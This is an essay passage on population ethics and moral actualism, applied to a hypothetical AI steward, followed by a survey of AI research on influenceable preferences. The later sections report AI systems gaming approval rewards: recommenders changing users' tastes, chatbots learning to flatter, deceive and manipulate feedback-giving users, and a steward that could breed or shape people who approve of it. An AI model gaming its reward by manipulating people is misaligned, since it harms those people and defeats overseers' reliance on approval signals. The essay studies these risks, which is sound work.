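The person-affecting view leaves open which people an outcome can be worse for. Moral actualism answers that only actual people count, meaning everyone who exists at some time given what the agent in fact does. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, distinguished two versions. Strong actualism judges every option, whether the agent takes it or not, by how it affects actual people. In the matrix, one finds the row for the option the agent actually takes, and the permissible options are those with the highest value in that row. Weak actualism judges each option by the people who would exist if the agent took it, so an option is permissible if it has the highest value in its own row. (Hare's own answer to non-identity cases resembles Wolf's, and goes by roles that different individuals could fill.)

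To fill in the rows, we need to compare a person's life with never existing. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* (2021), the philosopher Jack Spencer assumes that a happy life is better for a person than never existing, and a miserable one worse. This is controversial because it seems nothing can be better or worse for somebody who doesn't exist. Spencer replies that the comparison need hold only in worlds where the person exists. A living person, for example, can wish never to have been born. In the calculations, we can count non-existence as zero.

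In Spencer's case "Joy or Nothing", we can press a button to create a happy person, Joy, whose welfare would be 10, and our choice affects nobody else. If Joy exists, creating her has a value of 10 and not creating her has a value of 0. If she doesn't exist, both have a value of 0, because neither is better for anyone who exists. Strong actualism therefore implies that if we create Joy, we were obliged to, and that if we don't, either choice was permissible.

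There is *normative variance* when what an agent may do depends in this way on what the agent does. Let *C*(*a*) be the set of options that are permissible if the agent takes *a*. There is normative variance if *C*(*a*) differs from *C*(*b*) for some options *a* and *b*. Leaving Joy uncreated is permissible if we do it but not if we don't, and Spencer calls such an option *attractively* permissible.

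He thinks this is the right result. Many people accept a procreation asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to fail to create a happy one. On strong actualism, the obligation to create Joy exists only if we fulfil it, so nobody can violate it.

The theory goes wrong with unhappy people. Suppose we can create Misery, whose life would be miserable, and we decide not to. No actual person is then worse off under either option, so strong actualism implies that we could permissibly have created her. But if we had created her, she would have been actual, and creating her would have been wrong. Spencer calls such a permission *elusive*, meaning that it no longer holds once someone acts on it.

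In "Misery or Moremisery", we must create either Misery or a different person, Moremisery, whose life would be worse. *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025) gives figures for a case of this kind, with welfare of −5 for one person and −100 for the other. Under strong actualism, if we create Misery, only her welfare counts: −5 if we create her and 0 if we create Moremisery. So we should have created Moremisery. If we create Moremisery, only her welfare counts, which is −100 if we create her and 0 if we create Misery, so we should have created Misery. Whatever we do, strong actualism implies that we should have done the other thing. It seems plainly false that someone who has created Misery should have created a person with an even worse life.

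Cohen (2020) defends strong actualism in *An actualist explanation of the procreation asymmetry*, arguing that agents who don't yet know which world is actual should aim at what is permissible in expectation. On this view, anyone who creates a miserable child should expect actual people to be worse off than they could have been, and so has a reason not to create the child. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe the view as holding that wrongness comes in degrees and that creating the person at −5 is less wrong in expectation. They object that an agent who follows this advice still knows that she is doing something objectively wrong and that the option she rejects would be permissible.

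### Stable actualism

Spencer accepts attractive permissions and rejects elusive ones, on the principle that a fact can make an option permissible only if it would still hold if you took that option. He finds the same pattern in beliefs. Your evidence may make it likely that you would be a good politician. But if believing this would be strong evidence that you wouldn't be, your current evidence doesn't entitle you to believe it.

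To state the resulting theory, let *V*ₐ(*b*) be the value of option *b* from the standpoint that exists if the agent takes option *a*, which is the entry in row *a* and column *b*. Let *M*(*a*) be the set of options with the highest value in row *a*, and let *t* be the option the agent actually takes. Then

*b* stably maximises value if and only if *b* ∈ *M*(*t*) and *b* ∈ *M*(*b*).

Option *b* must rank highest both in the actual row and in its own row. Stable actualism holds that if any options stably maximise value, exactly those options are permissible.

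It agrees with strong actualism about Joy. If we create her, creating her is the only option at the top of the actual row, so only that option is permissible. If we don't, both options tie at the top of the actual row and each is at the top of its own row, so both are permissible. It also implies that creating Misery is wrong whether or not we create her, because that option isn't at the top of its own row.

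For the three policies, *M*(A) contains only A, *M*(B) only B, and *M*(C) only C. If the steward takes A, then A is the only policy at the top of the actual row. A is also at the top of its own row, so it is the only permissible policy. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so whichever policy the steward takes is the only one it was permitted to take.

An actualist has to count the present generation, because these people exist under every policy, but counting them changes the result only while the new population is small. Suppose again that the new people outnumber them by *n* to one and that we may add the ratings up. If the steward takes C, the totals for actual people are 6*n* + 5 for A, 5*n* + 7 for B and 10*n* + 1 for C. C comes top once *n* is above 1.2, even though the present generation rates it at 1. By then A and B also come top in their own rows.

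These calculations use people's preferences. Spencer's theory concerns their interests, but he notes that the same structure applies to preferences. An agent has to move to either "Glad City" or "Town". If she moves to Glad City, she will come to prefer it, and if she moves to Town, she will be indifferent between them. If prudence means satisfying the preferences one actually has, moving to Glad City is like creating Joy.

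The loop is tighter when a choice decides who exists than when it decides what people want. If each group's rating of its own outcome counts as its welfare, and its welfare counts as zero wherever its members don't exist, the rows become 9, 0, 0; 0, 8, 0; and 0, 0, 10. As long as nobody would exist under more than one policy, any policy whose people have lives worth living will have the highest entry in its own row. This is true even if the steward doesn't influence anyone's tastes.

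Spencer accepts the corresponding consequence for individuals. In "Joy or Lesserjoy", we choose between creating a happy person, Joy, and a different, less happy person, Lesserjoy. On his theory, "we're obligated to create whoever we create". Many philosophers think that we should create Joy regardless of which one we actually create. One of Spencer's two replies is that if we do create Lesserjoy, we should be glad of it and not wish we had created Joy instead. He finds it odd that we could rightly be glad of a choice we knew beforehand to be wrong. Harman's cases of later gladness were meant to show that this can happen.

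His other reply splits the choice in two. Suppose there is one button for Joy and another for Lesserjoy. The procreation asymmetry permits not pressing Joy's button and permits pressing Lesserjoy's, so it is puzzling that doing both should be wrong. The argument depends on two further principles: that choices permissible independently of each other are permissible together, and that a permissible option stays permissible when we remove some alternatives. Spencer finds both plausible but not beyond doubt.

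The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2021), in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, sides with Harman about gladness and rejects the asymmetry that the splitting argument depends on. He thinks it is wrong not to create Joy if creating her really requires no sacrifice. In his view, partiality towards actual people is reasonable, but only once it is settled who will exist. Until then, you have to treat the matter as open, and deliberately choosing the less happy life would be perverse. Spencer answered in the comments that he can see why existence should matter morally but not why a position in time should. That is a fair challenge to a general theory of value, but a steward has to choose before any of the new people exist, when Chappell's partiality gives it no reason to favour the C-people.

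Bykvist's *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007) defends normative variance against the charge of paradox, but also points out that a theory that allows it is a poor guide to action. To find out whether an option is right, you must first know whether you will take it, and once you know that, there is nothing left to deliberate about. Spencer replies that deliberation can at least eliminate every option that would be wrong if you took it. Choosing among the rest then takes an act of will, as it does for Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two equally good bales of hay. This is harmless for the donkey because the bales are alike, but the steward would be choosing at will between A, B and C, which are very different.

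### Wilma and the Parent Trap

Sometimes no option stably maximises value, as in "Misery or Moremisery". Spencer offers two ways of completing his theory for these cases. Hardline actualism implies that every option is then wrong. Hierarchical actualism makes the option with the least *regret* permissible, where an option's regret is the highest value in its own row minus its own value there. The regrets are 5 for creating Misery and 100 for creating Moremisery, so we should create Misery. (Applied to the figures for the marriage dilemma, the rule produces a tie, because marrying and staying single both have a regret of 2.)

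Campbell and Kaczmarek think that all these theories fail in a fairly ordinary family decision. Wilma can stay childless, with a welfare of 10. She has a genetic disease that would make her child, Pebbles, miserable, but having even a miserable child would meet her emotional needs. In that case her own welfare would be 12 and Pebbles's −1. She could also take a cure before conceiving, which would give Pebbles a welfare of 10 but cost Wilma so much that hers would fall to 2. The standpoint matrix adds up the welfare of whoever exists in each row:

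| | Stay childless | Have Pebbles without the cure | Have Pebbles with the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilma only | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Wilma and Pebbles (no cure) | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Wilma and Pebbles (cure) | 10 | 11 | 12 |

If Wilma stays childless, only her own welfare counts, and she would have been better off having Pebbles without the cure. The regret of staying childless is therefore 12 − 10 = 2. The regret of having Pebbles is 12 − 11 = 1 without the cure and 0 with it. Hierarchical actualism implies that Wilma must take the cure and have the child, although this leaves her with a welfare of 2 instead of the 10 she would have had if she stayed childless. Strong, weak and hardline actualism also imply that she can avoid wrongdoing only by doing this.

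This is hard to reconcile with a permission not to create happy people. Staying childless is wrong only because it is worse for Wilma than having a miserable child, which she mustn't do anyway. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap. They think it applies whenever giving the child a better life would benefit the child more than it would harm the parent. That is slightly too broad, because the child's life must also be good enough to make up for what the parent loses by not staying childless. If Wilma's cure only raised Pebbles from −100 to −50, staying childless would have the least regret.

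To address the objection that Wilma has a special permission to favour herself, Campbell and Kaczmarek imagine that someone else makes the decision, with nothing personally at stake. The theories still require the decision-maker to create Pebbles, even though this makes Wilma worse off. This version is closer to a steward's position. A steward could be obliged to add happy people to the population and make existing people worse off, because there was a third policy that would benefit existing people by creating miserable ones.

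Campbell and Kaczmarek then propose two repairs to stable actualism for cases where no option stably maximises value. The first makes every option permissible. The second makes an option permissible if the option that beats it in its own row is itself beaten in the same way. Either repair lets Wilma stay childless. But suppose her only choices are to stay childless at 10, or to rise to 11 by having a child whose welfare is −1,000. If she stays childless, having the child scores higher in her own row, by 11 to 10. If she has the child, staying childless scores higher in the row for the two of them, by 10 to −989. Each option is beaten by the other, so both repairs allow her to have the child. Hierarchical actualism gets this case right, since the regret is 1 if she stays childless and 999 if she has the child, but it requires her to have Pebbles in the earlier case.

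### Judging options by the harm they do

Other theories avoid the Parent Trap by comparing the harm each option does. In Wilma's case, staying childless leaves her 2 short of her best outcome. Having Pebbles without the cure leaves Pebbles 11 short of hers, and having Pebbles with the cure leaves Wilma 10 short. A rule of minimising total harm therefore permits Wilma to stay childless. On Michael McDermott's version, an act is wrong only if somebody can reasonably object to it, which requires an alternative that is better for the objector and does less harm overall. This version also permits staying childless, as do theories that Campbell and Kaczmarek attribute to Joe Horton and Abelard Podgorski.

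The simple rule also has a defect. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2026) adapts a case from Jacob Ross in which we have three options. We can create no one and leave Anne at a welfare level of 1, create Bob and put them both at 10, or create Bob at 1,000 and put Anne at −2,000. The total harms are 9, 990 and 2,010, so minimising harm means leaving Anne at 1 and not creating Bob, although both would have good lives at 10. The second option counts as harming Bob by 990 because he would be at 1,000 in the third, which nobody should choose.

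McDermott and Horton designed their theories to avoid this result, but Campbell and Kaczmarek prove that every theory of this family must give up something plausible. They count an option as harming a person if that person would be better off under some alternative, or has a bad life and wouldn't exist under some alternative. Their example involves Ella, who exists in any case, and a large number of people who may or may not:

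| | Ella | Each of *n* other people |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | would not exist |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

The argument then runs:

1. If options 1 and 3 are the only choices, option 1 harms no one, because Ella is slightly better off under it and the others don't exist. An option that harms no one is permissible. So option 3 is not required.
2. Adding option 2 to the list doesn't make option 3 required. Option 1 now harms Ella, since she could have had a good life, but it would be absurd to have to spare her that harm by doing her a greater one.
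3. With option 2 available, option 1 is wrong, because it gives the only person who exists a bad life when everyone could have had a good one.
4. Option 2 is wrong too, if *n* and the welfare on offer under option 3 are large enough. There must be some limit to how many people a permissible option can harm, and how severely, when the alternatives harm only one person, and much less.
5. At least one option is permissible. Only option 3 is left, and an option is required if it is the only permissible one. This contradicts step 2.

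(The limit in step 4 has to be the same for all cases. The paper's formal wording lets it vary from case to case, which would make the condition empty, but putting the limit first repairs this without changing the argument.)

A defender of harm avoidance could deny step 4 by giving people who exist in any case absolute priority over people whose existence depends on the choice, as long as the latter have good lives. This would require a steward to always put the present generation first. Campbell and Kaczmarek object with the example of Josie, whose welfare will be 101 if we create *n* people with welfare 1, or 99 if we create those same people with welfare 99. Absolute priority for Josie requires the first option, however large *n* is. Few would accept that, even among those who want to avoid harm.

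Campbell and Kaczmarek suspect that the procreation asymmetry itself is at fault, since any principle that respects it will probably yield step 1. Their proof covers choices about whether to *add* people, but not choices between different people, such as Bob at 1 or Carl at 10, where neither option harms anyone in their sense. They allow a theory to count the fact that Bob would be worse off than Carl as a separate reason against creating Bob. Policies A, B and C differ in which people they create, so a rule based only on harm to those people gives no reason against any of the three.

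### Policies that fail by their own standard

Suppose the steward has a fourth policy, D, whose people would rate outcome A at 7 and their own outcome at only 3. Weak actualism rules D out because D isn't top in its own row, and stable actualism rules it out too. If the steward chooses D anyway, it should have chosen A, which is top in both the D-people's row and the A-people's row. Reaching this verdict doesn't require a neutral standpoint, because the people living under D would themselves object to D, and the people living under A would have no matching objection to A.

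These theories are therefore most useful against self-defeating policies, at least when some alternative passes its own test. When every option is self-defeating, the theories disagree. Wilma's case shows that they can also condemn a self-defeating option too readily, since staying childless fails its own test only because of an alternative that is wrong anyway. But all the actualist theories permit a policy that ranks first in its own row. Bykvist's diagonal can decide between A, B and C because it compares how satisfied each group is with its own outcome, but it favours the policy that made its people easiest to satisfy.

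The steward can also easily avoid the verdict against D by bringing up the D-people to rate life under D at 8. D then passes the same test as A, B and C, although nothing has changed except what its people want.

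## What an AI does when it is rewarded for approval it can influence

If a steward's designers reward it for approval, and changing people is one way to get approval, they are rewarding it for changing people. The steward could bring people up to like whatever policy it has chosen without being cynical. AI researchers have mostly studied this in recommender systems and chatbots, which influence people far less than a steward would.

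*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gave an early demonstration in a simulation of a small media feed. A standard learning algorithm learned to raise its reward by recommending items that changed what the simulated users liked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) then stated the problem in a general form, and much of the later work starts from that formulation.

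### Wants as something the AI can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's decisions with a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what people want and never changes.

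Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function change. The person's "cognitive state", θ, includes anything that affects how they would judge a step, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which scores taking action *a* in world state *s* and arriving in *s*′. The transition rule *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so one action can change both the world and how the person judges it.

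A person in one cognitive state can also score what the AI does to them in another. I may want my assistant to refuse me cigarettes next year even if I beg for them then. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function that could arise. In a matrix of standpoints like those in the previous section, no column would have the highest score in every row.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

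In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy content. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and if the AI stops, he goes back to being his old self. His scores for a single step are:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Both policies are self-validating, since Bob will be glad of whichever one the AI follows.

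Suppose the designers reward the AI at each step according to what Bob wants at that step. The first video scores −100, because the old Bob is judging it, and every later one scores 100. Over *H* steps, showing him a video at every step scores 100*H* − 200, and doing nothing scores 10*H*. Over two steps, the videos score 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three, the videos score 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. So an AI that plans more than two steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he is strongly against it at the start.

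Someone might defend this result on the grounds that Bob gets more of what he wants if the numbers are right, but this requires adding up the scores of his two selves on one scale. That is as doubtful here as it was for the A-people and C-people. Carroll and colleagues also consider letting the present Bob strengthen his objection in proportion to the number of steps, so that it isn't outweighed. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

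The scores can also omit differences that matter to people. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but when she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but an objective that depends only on the structure and the scores has to treat the two alike. One could reply that the scores should have included whatever separates the cases. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that anyone could get people to express all of it as rewards.

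### Why a long reign makes influence pay

Whether an AI influenced someone depends on how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the AI never does anything. A policy influences people if it changes how likely their wants are to develop in particular ways, compared with inaction. The AI has an *influence incentive* if every policy that best achieves its objective influences people. It can have this incentive without aiming to change anyone. For example, an AI whose only goal was to act at random would have an influence incentive if random actions happened to alter people.

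Bob's case illustrates a more general theorem. Suppose there are two possible sets of wants, the ones a person starts with and new ones that the AI can bring about and that then last for good. Suppose also that people with the new wants can score higher per step in the long run than people with the old wants ever could. Then if the AI gets its reward from people's wants at each step, and plans far enough ahead, every best policy changes them. (The proof assumes a finite model with no chance events.)

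This is because the AI loses points for the change only once but gains points at every step afterwards. Over a long enough plan, the gains outweigh the loss, however much people would hate the change beforehand. For example, a change that loses 5,000 points, measured by what people want now, and then gains 10 points a year makes up the loss in 500 years. That timescale is irrelevant to a chatbot, but it might matter to a governing AI.

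Making the AI plan less far ahead prevents influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it encourages influence whose harms come late. Clickbait raises a user's engagement at once, then leaves them disillusioned with everything the site recommends. A system that plans one step ahead always shows clickbait to a trusting user, while one that plans further ahead learns to hold back. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. They also construct an artificial case in which influence is the best policy for plans of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones, so either shortening or lengthening the horizon can introduce influence.

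### Eight objectives

If changing the length of the plan doesn't solve the problem, perhaps the designers should choose more carefully whose wants count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice.

| Objective | How the AI judges what happens | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By what the person wants at each step | It converts Bob if the plan is longer than two steps |
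| Final reward | By what the person wants at the end | It converts Bob even in one step, because his earlier wants never count |
| Initial reward | By what the person wanted at the start | It holds people to old wants, and can still change them |
| Natural-shifts reward | By what the person would have wanted by then if the AI had done nothing | It can't help people to better wants than those, and can still change them |
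| Constrained real-time reward | By what the person wants at each step, provided that their wants develop as they would under inaction | It rules out good influence as well, and often leaves the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | By present wants, one step ahead | It serves clickbait, and the AI is worse at anything that takes planning |
| Privileged reward | By one set of wants that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change people |
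| ParetoUD | Every possible self must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and worse for none | It often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks already use something close to real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, which is close to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

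An AI can have reason to change people's wants even under initial reward, which looks like the safest choice because it serves only the wants people started with. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and score it at −10 for every step he spends in it. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one indefinitely. It changes his wants because the only way to fulfill his original ambition is to put him in a life that changes what he wants. Derek is in the same position as the person in Bykvist's example, who will have regrets whether they marry or stay single.

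When a person's initial wants are already the product of influence, an AI rewarded for satisfying those wants preserves the effects of that influence. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his wants, the AI keeps him a conspiracy theorist and pulls him back if he recovers. Recording his wants again every year might not help, because he would ask for the same things each time.

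The last rule in the table, ParetoUD, is the most cautious because it can't leave any possible self worse off than if the AI had done nothing. It selects inaction in four of Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples. In the fifth, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The rule selects this intervention, and Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether that is acceptable.

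If the rule treats the A-people, B-people and C-people as possible selves, it selects whichever outcome would follow from doing nothing. Suppose that outcome is A. The A-people like A best, so they block B and C. If it is B or C instead, the B-people or the C-people block the alternatives in the same way. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice. A steward shapes people whatever it does, so someone would have to choose which policy counts as doing nothing, and that choice would determine the outcome.

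It also doesn't help to treat people's wants as one more feature of the world and give the AI a single fixed reward function that covers them. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can always do this once they have settled on an objective, but settling on one was the original difficulty.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy when wants change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people find acceptable ways to help friends whose wants are changing, without a theory of how to do it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran 2026) builds on their model and argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not inherently bad, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it.

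### Assistants that hold people to their past

Bob's AI pushes him towards new wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026 by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models the opposite danger, in which assistants hold people back by serving them faithfully.

The simulations contain 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, and another list represents the values that would suit current conditions best. Conditions drift, and people adapt to them, copy their neighbours and change a little at random. Each assistant continually updates an estimate of its user's values, and talking to the assistant and relying on it moves the user's values towards that estimate.

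For one person and one assistant, leaving out neighbours and randomness, two equations describe the process. Let *V* be the person's values, *M* the assistant's picture of them, and *E* the best values for current conditions, which move at a steady speed *v*. Then

rate of change of *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

rate of change of *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, *w* is how quickly people learn from conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. In the long run all three move at speed *v*. For the picture to keep pace, it has to trail the person by *v*/λ, so the assistant pulls the person backwards with a force of α*v*/λ. Conditions have to overcome this pull and also move the person forward at speed *v*, so *w* times the person's lag must equal *v* + α*v*/λ. The lag is therefore

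(α + λ)/(λ*w*) × *v*

At the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, people's values end up 40*v* behind conditions. Without AI influence (α = 0) the lag is 20*v*, so the assistant's influence doubles it. An assistant that updated its picture ten times as fast would cut the lag to 22*v*.

People in this model would have trouble noticing the problem. They decide how much to use an assistant by how well its picture matches their own values, and the mismatch, *v*/λ, doesn't depend on the strength of the assistant's pull, α. A stronger pull therefore leaves people further behind conditions without increasing the mismatch. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one of their simulations, two populations faced a sudden large change in conditions. The people with weakly pulling assistants soon recovered, while those with strongly pulling ones stayed badly adapted and kept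 using their assistants.

So far, *E* has been a standard outside the AI's control. Tomašev and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of the model, in which institutions respond to what people value, so that *E* also moves towards the population's average. If institutions do this at the same rate at which people learn from conditions, then with the default settings *E* moves at a third of its outside speed, compared with half if the assistants have no influence. The lag is about 13*v*, where *v* is now the outside speed. This is smaller than the earlier 40*v* only because the standard has slowed down, and people are changing three times more slowly than before.

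A steward would have more direct control. It runs the institutions and much of the economy, so it may be the main reason that conditions change at all. If it stopped them from changing, *v* and the lag would both be zero, and its people would be perfectly adapted to a world that it had frozen. The model has no penalty for this. It also doesn't distinguish good drift from bad, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. They note that if conditions were drifting towards the loss of human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect them.

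### How much people change without a push

These models assume that people's wants, and how those wants change, are known. In practice, people's judgments shift even when nobody is trying to influence them, which makes an AI's influence hard to measure.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which came up twice. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the trade-off was harder.

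The researchers also trained AI models to predict people's choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied than for people who were steady in both. Predictions for the unsteady group also usually got worse over time.

Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about or just been tired, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone. The difference matters because an AI should presumably follow someone's considered view but not choices they made because they were tired. Elster faced much the same difficulty with the labourer who either learned to like the city or merely got used to it.

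The participants were laypeople answering hypothetical questions over two weeks, so the study is weak evidence of how far people's views drift over decades. But it does suggest how an audit of a steward might go wrong. If 15% of citizens changed their minds on some question after a year of its rule, auditors would need a comparison group to tell how many would have done so anyway, and there is none if the steward governs everyone.

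### Experiments on influence

Randomised experiments do have comparison groups, and since 2025 several have found that conversations with an AI change what people believe, value or choose.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal and then discussed it by text with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders included professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than even the best of the humans, when the researchers gave them time to prepare and paid them bonuses based on how they did relative to it.

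An AI can influence people without intending to persuade them. In the experiments reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot no values to promote and told it to leave the recommendation to the participant. A conversation of at most ten minutes still shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with people who received AI material without interacting. The effect was temporary, but the values that are active when someone makes a decision are the most likely to affect it. A steward that used an AI interviewer to ask people about their values could change their answers in the process.

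Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied preferences about AI itself. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. The shift also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. In a separate trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

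Some of this may be ordinary learning. People rated the AI as much more supportive after the conversation than they had expected, and finding something better than expected is a good reason to choose it again. Other changes are harder to describe as learning. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked to AI systems over three weeks, and a flattering AI made their dealings with other people seem more of a chore. If an AI makes human company less enjoyable, more people will say they prefer the AI.

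The experiment most directly relevant to approval is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which studied shopping. People using a search page picked a sponsored product about 22% of the time. With a chatbot that only listed the sponsored products first, they did so 26.8% of the time, a difference that could have been chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored products, the figure rose to 55.5%, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and people had been warned beforehand. The people it steered valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen freely, so a shop that surveyed its customers would have found no sign of the steering.

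Data from real use are more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined chatbot conversations that could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, their value judgments or their actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually become distorted, but it stayed above average where users had taken on a distorted picture of reality. This is consistent with people being able to object only to damage they can see. A steward that waited for complaints would hear about some of its mistakes, but probably not about false beliefs it had spread itself.

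Approval also tends to grow with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to chatbots over multiple sessions, and in every condition they came to find the chatbot more competent and useful and to feel closer to it. The chatbots may have deserved this, but a steward's ratings could rise in the same way over decades without its policies improving.

### What happens when developers train on approval

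Most of these experiments measure how an AI affects people after its developers have finished training it. When an AI is trained on approval, its effects on people feed back into its training, and it adjusts to whatever earns more approval.

Meta has tried this with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would, then trained the chatbot partly on those predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a version that gave Love a small weight got 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and a version that gave it a larger weight got 28% more.

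Helpfulness also fell more in the version with the larger weight, and safety fell in both versions. People seldom send a heart after a refusal, even a correct one, so the prediction model gave good refusals lower scores. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly. When the researchers optimized too hard for the Love score, the chatbot began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often leave a heart when saying goodbye.

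Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot changed what people wanted, so their study is evidence only that a chatbot trained on approval learns easy ways to get it. Chatbots can also be trained to change beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to train a model that predicts how much each turn of a conversation will change someone's mind. Training chatbots for persuasion could make them substantially more persuasive. Even a developer who wants only approval may end up with a persuasive chatbot if persuaded people approve more.

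*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes chatbots that learned to manipulate the simulated users whose feedback they were trained on. Some of these users rewarded harmful behaviour such as flattery or deception. Even when only a very small fraction of users could be won over this way, a chatbot could learn to target them. A chatbot has to find such people among its existing users, but a governing AI that sets population policy could also increase their number.

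### From changing people to creating them

The work so far concerns people who exist whatever the AI does. Tomašev and colleagues never add or remove anyone in their simulations, and warn that their results therefore apply only within a generation. None of these models covers a steward that changes both which people exist and what they want.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe a whole society if θ stood for its combined preferences. This would be a start, but it would hide the difference between the two loops. If support for a policy rose from 40% to 60%, θ would change in the same way whether the steward had persuaded existing people or arranged for more supporters to be born. But only persuasion would leave people who could complain that the steward had altered them.

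To distinguish the two, the model's state would have to include a list of everyone alive, each with their own θ. The transition rule would have to cover births, deaths and the copying of uploads, and the steward's actions would have to include creating people with particular wants. This isn't especially hard to write down, but several parts of the original model stop working once the list of people can change.

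One is the scale of the scores. If the population is fixed, adding the same constant to everyone's score raises every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If policies lead to different numbers of births, adding a constant can reverse the ranking. Ten people who score 3 each have a total of 30, and twenty who score 2 each have a total of 40. If we lower everyone's score by 2, the totals are 10 and 0. So the steward needs to know which score is as good as not existing, which wasn't necessary in Bob's case.

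Births also let the steward avoid the initial loss of points, which was the only thing that restrained it. Converting Bob loses 110 points at the first step, because he scores the first video at −100 when the steward could have shown him one he would score at 10. A new person whom the steward has designed to love conspiracy content scores that first video at 100. This person has no earlier self to object, so the steward doesn't need a long plan. Existing people might dislike the creation of such a person, and their scores would count, but they would soon be a minority.

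The objectives that look back to a time before the AI's influence have a different problem, because they can't account for many of the people born later. Initial reward leaves out all of them, so a steward that followed it would serve a single generation forever. Natural-shifts reward relies on what each person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but most of the people a steward brings about would not have existed in that case, so the reward is undefined for them. Comparing the overall mix of wants in the population, instead of each person's wants, would avoid this gap, but the steward could then replace everyone with different people who had the same wants in the same proportions, and it would count as having had no influence.

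ParetoUD would become even stricter. It gives a veto to every self that could exist under some policy, and a steward able to design minds could create one that wants only for the steward to do nothing. That mind would veto everything except inaction, even if the steward never created it.

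## Judging by earlier, idealised or averaged preferences

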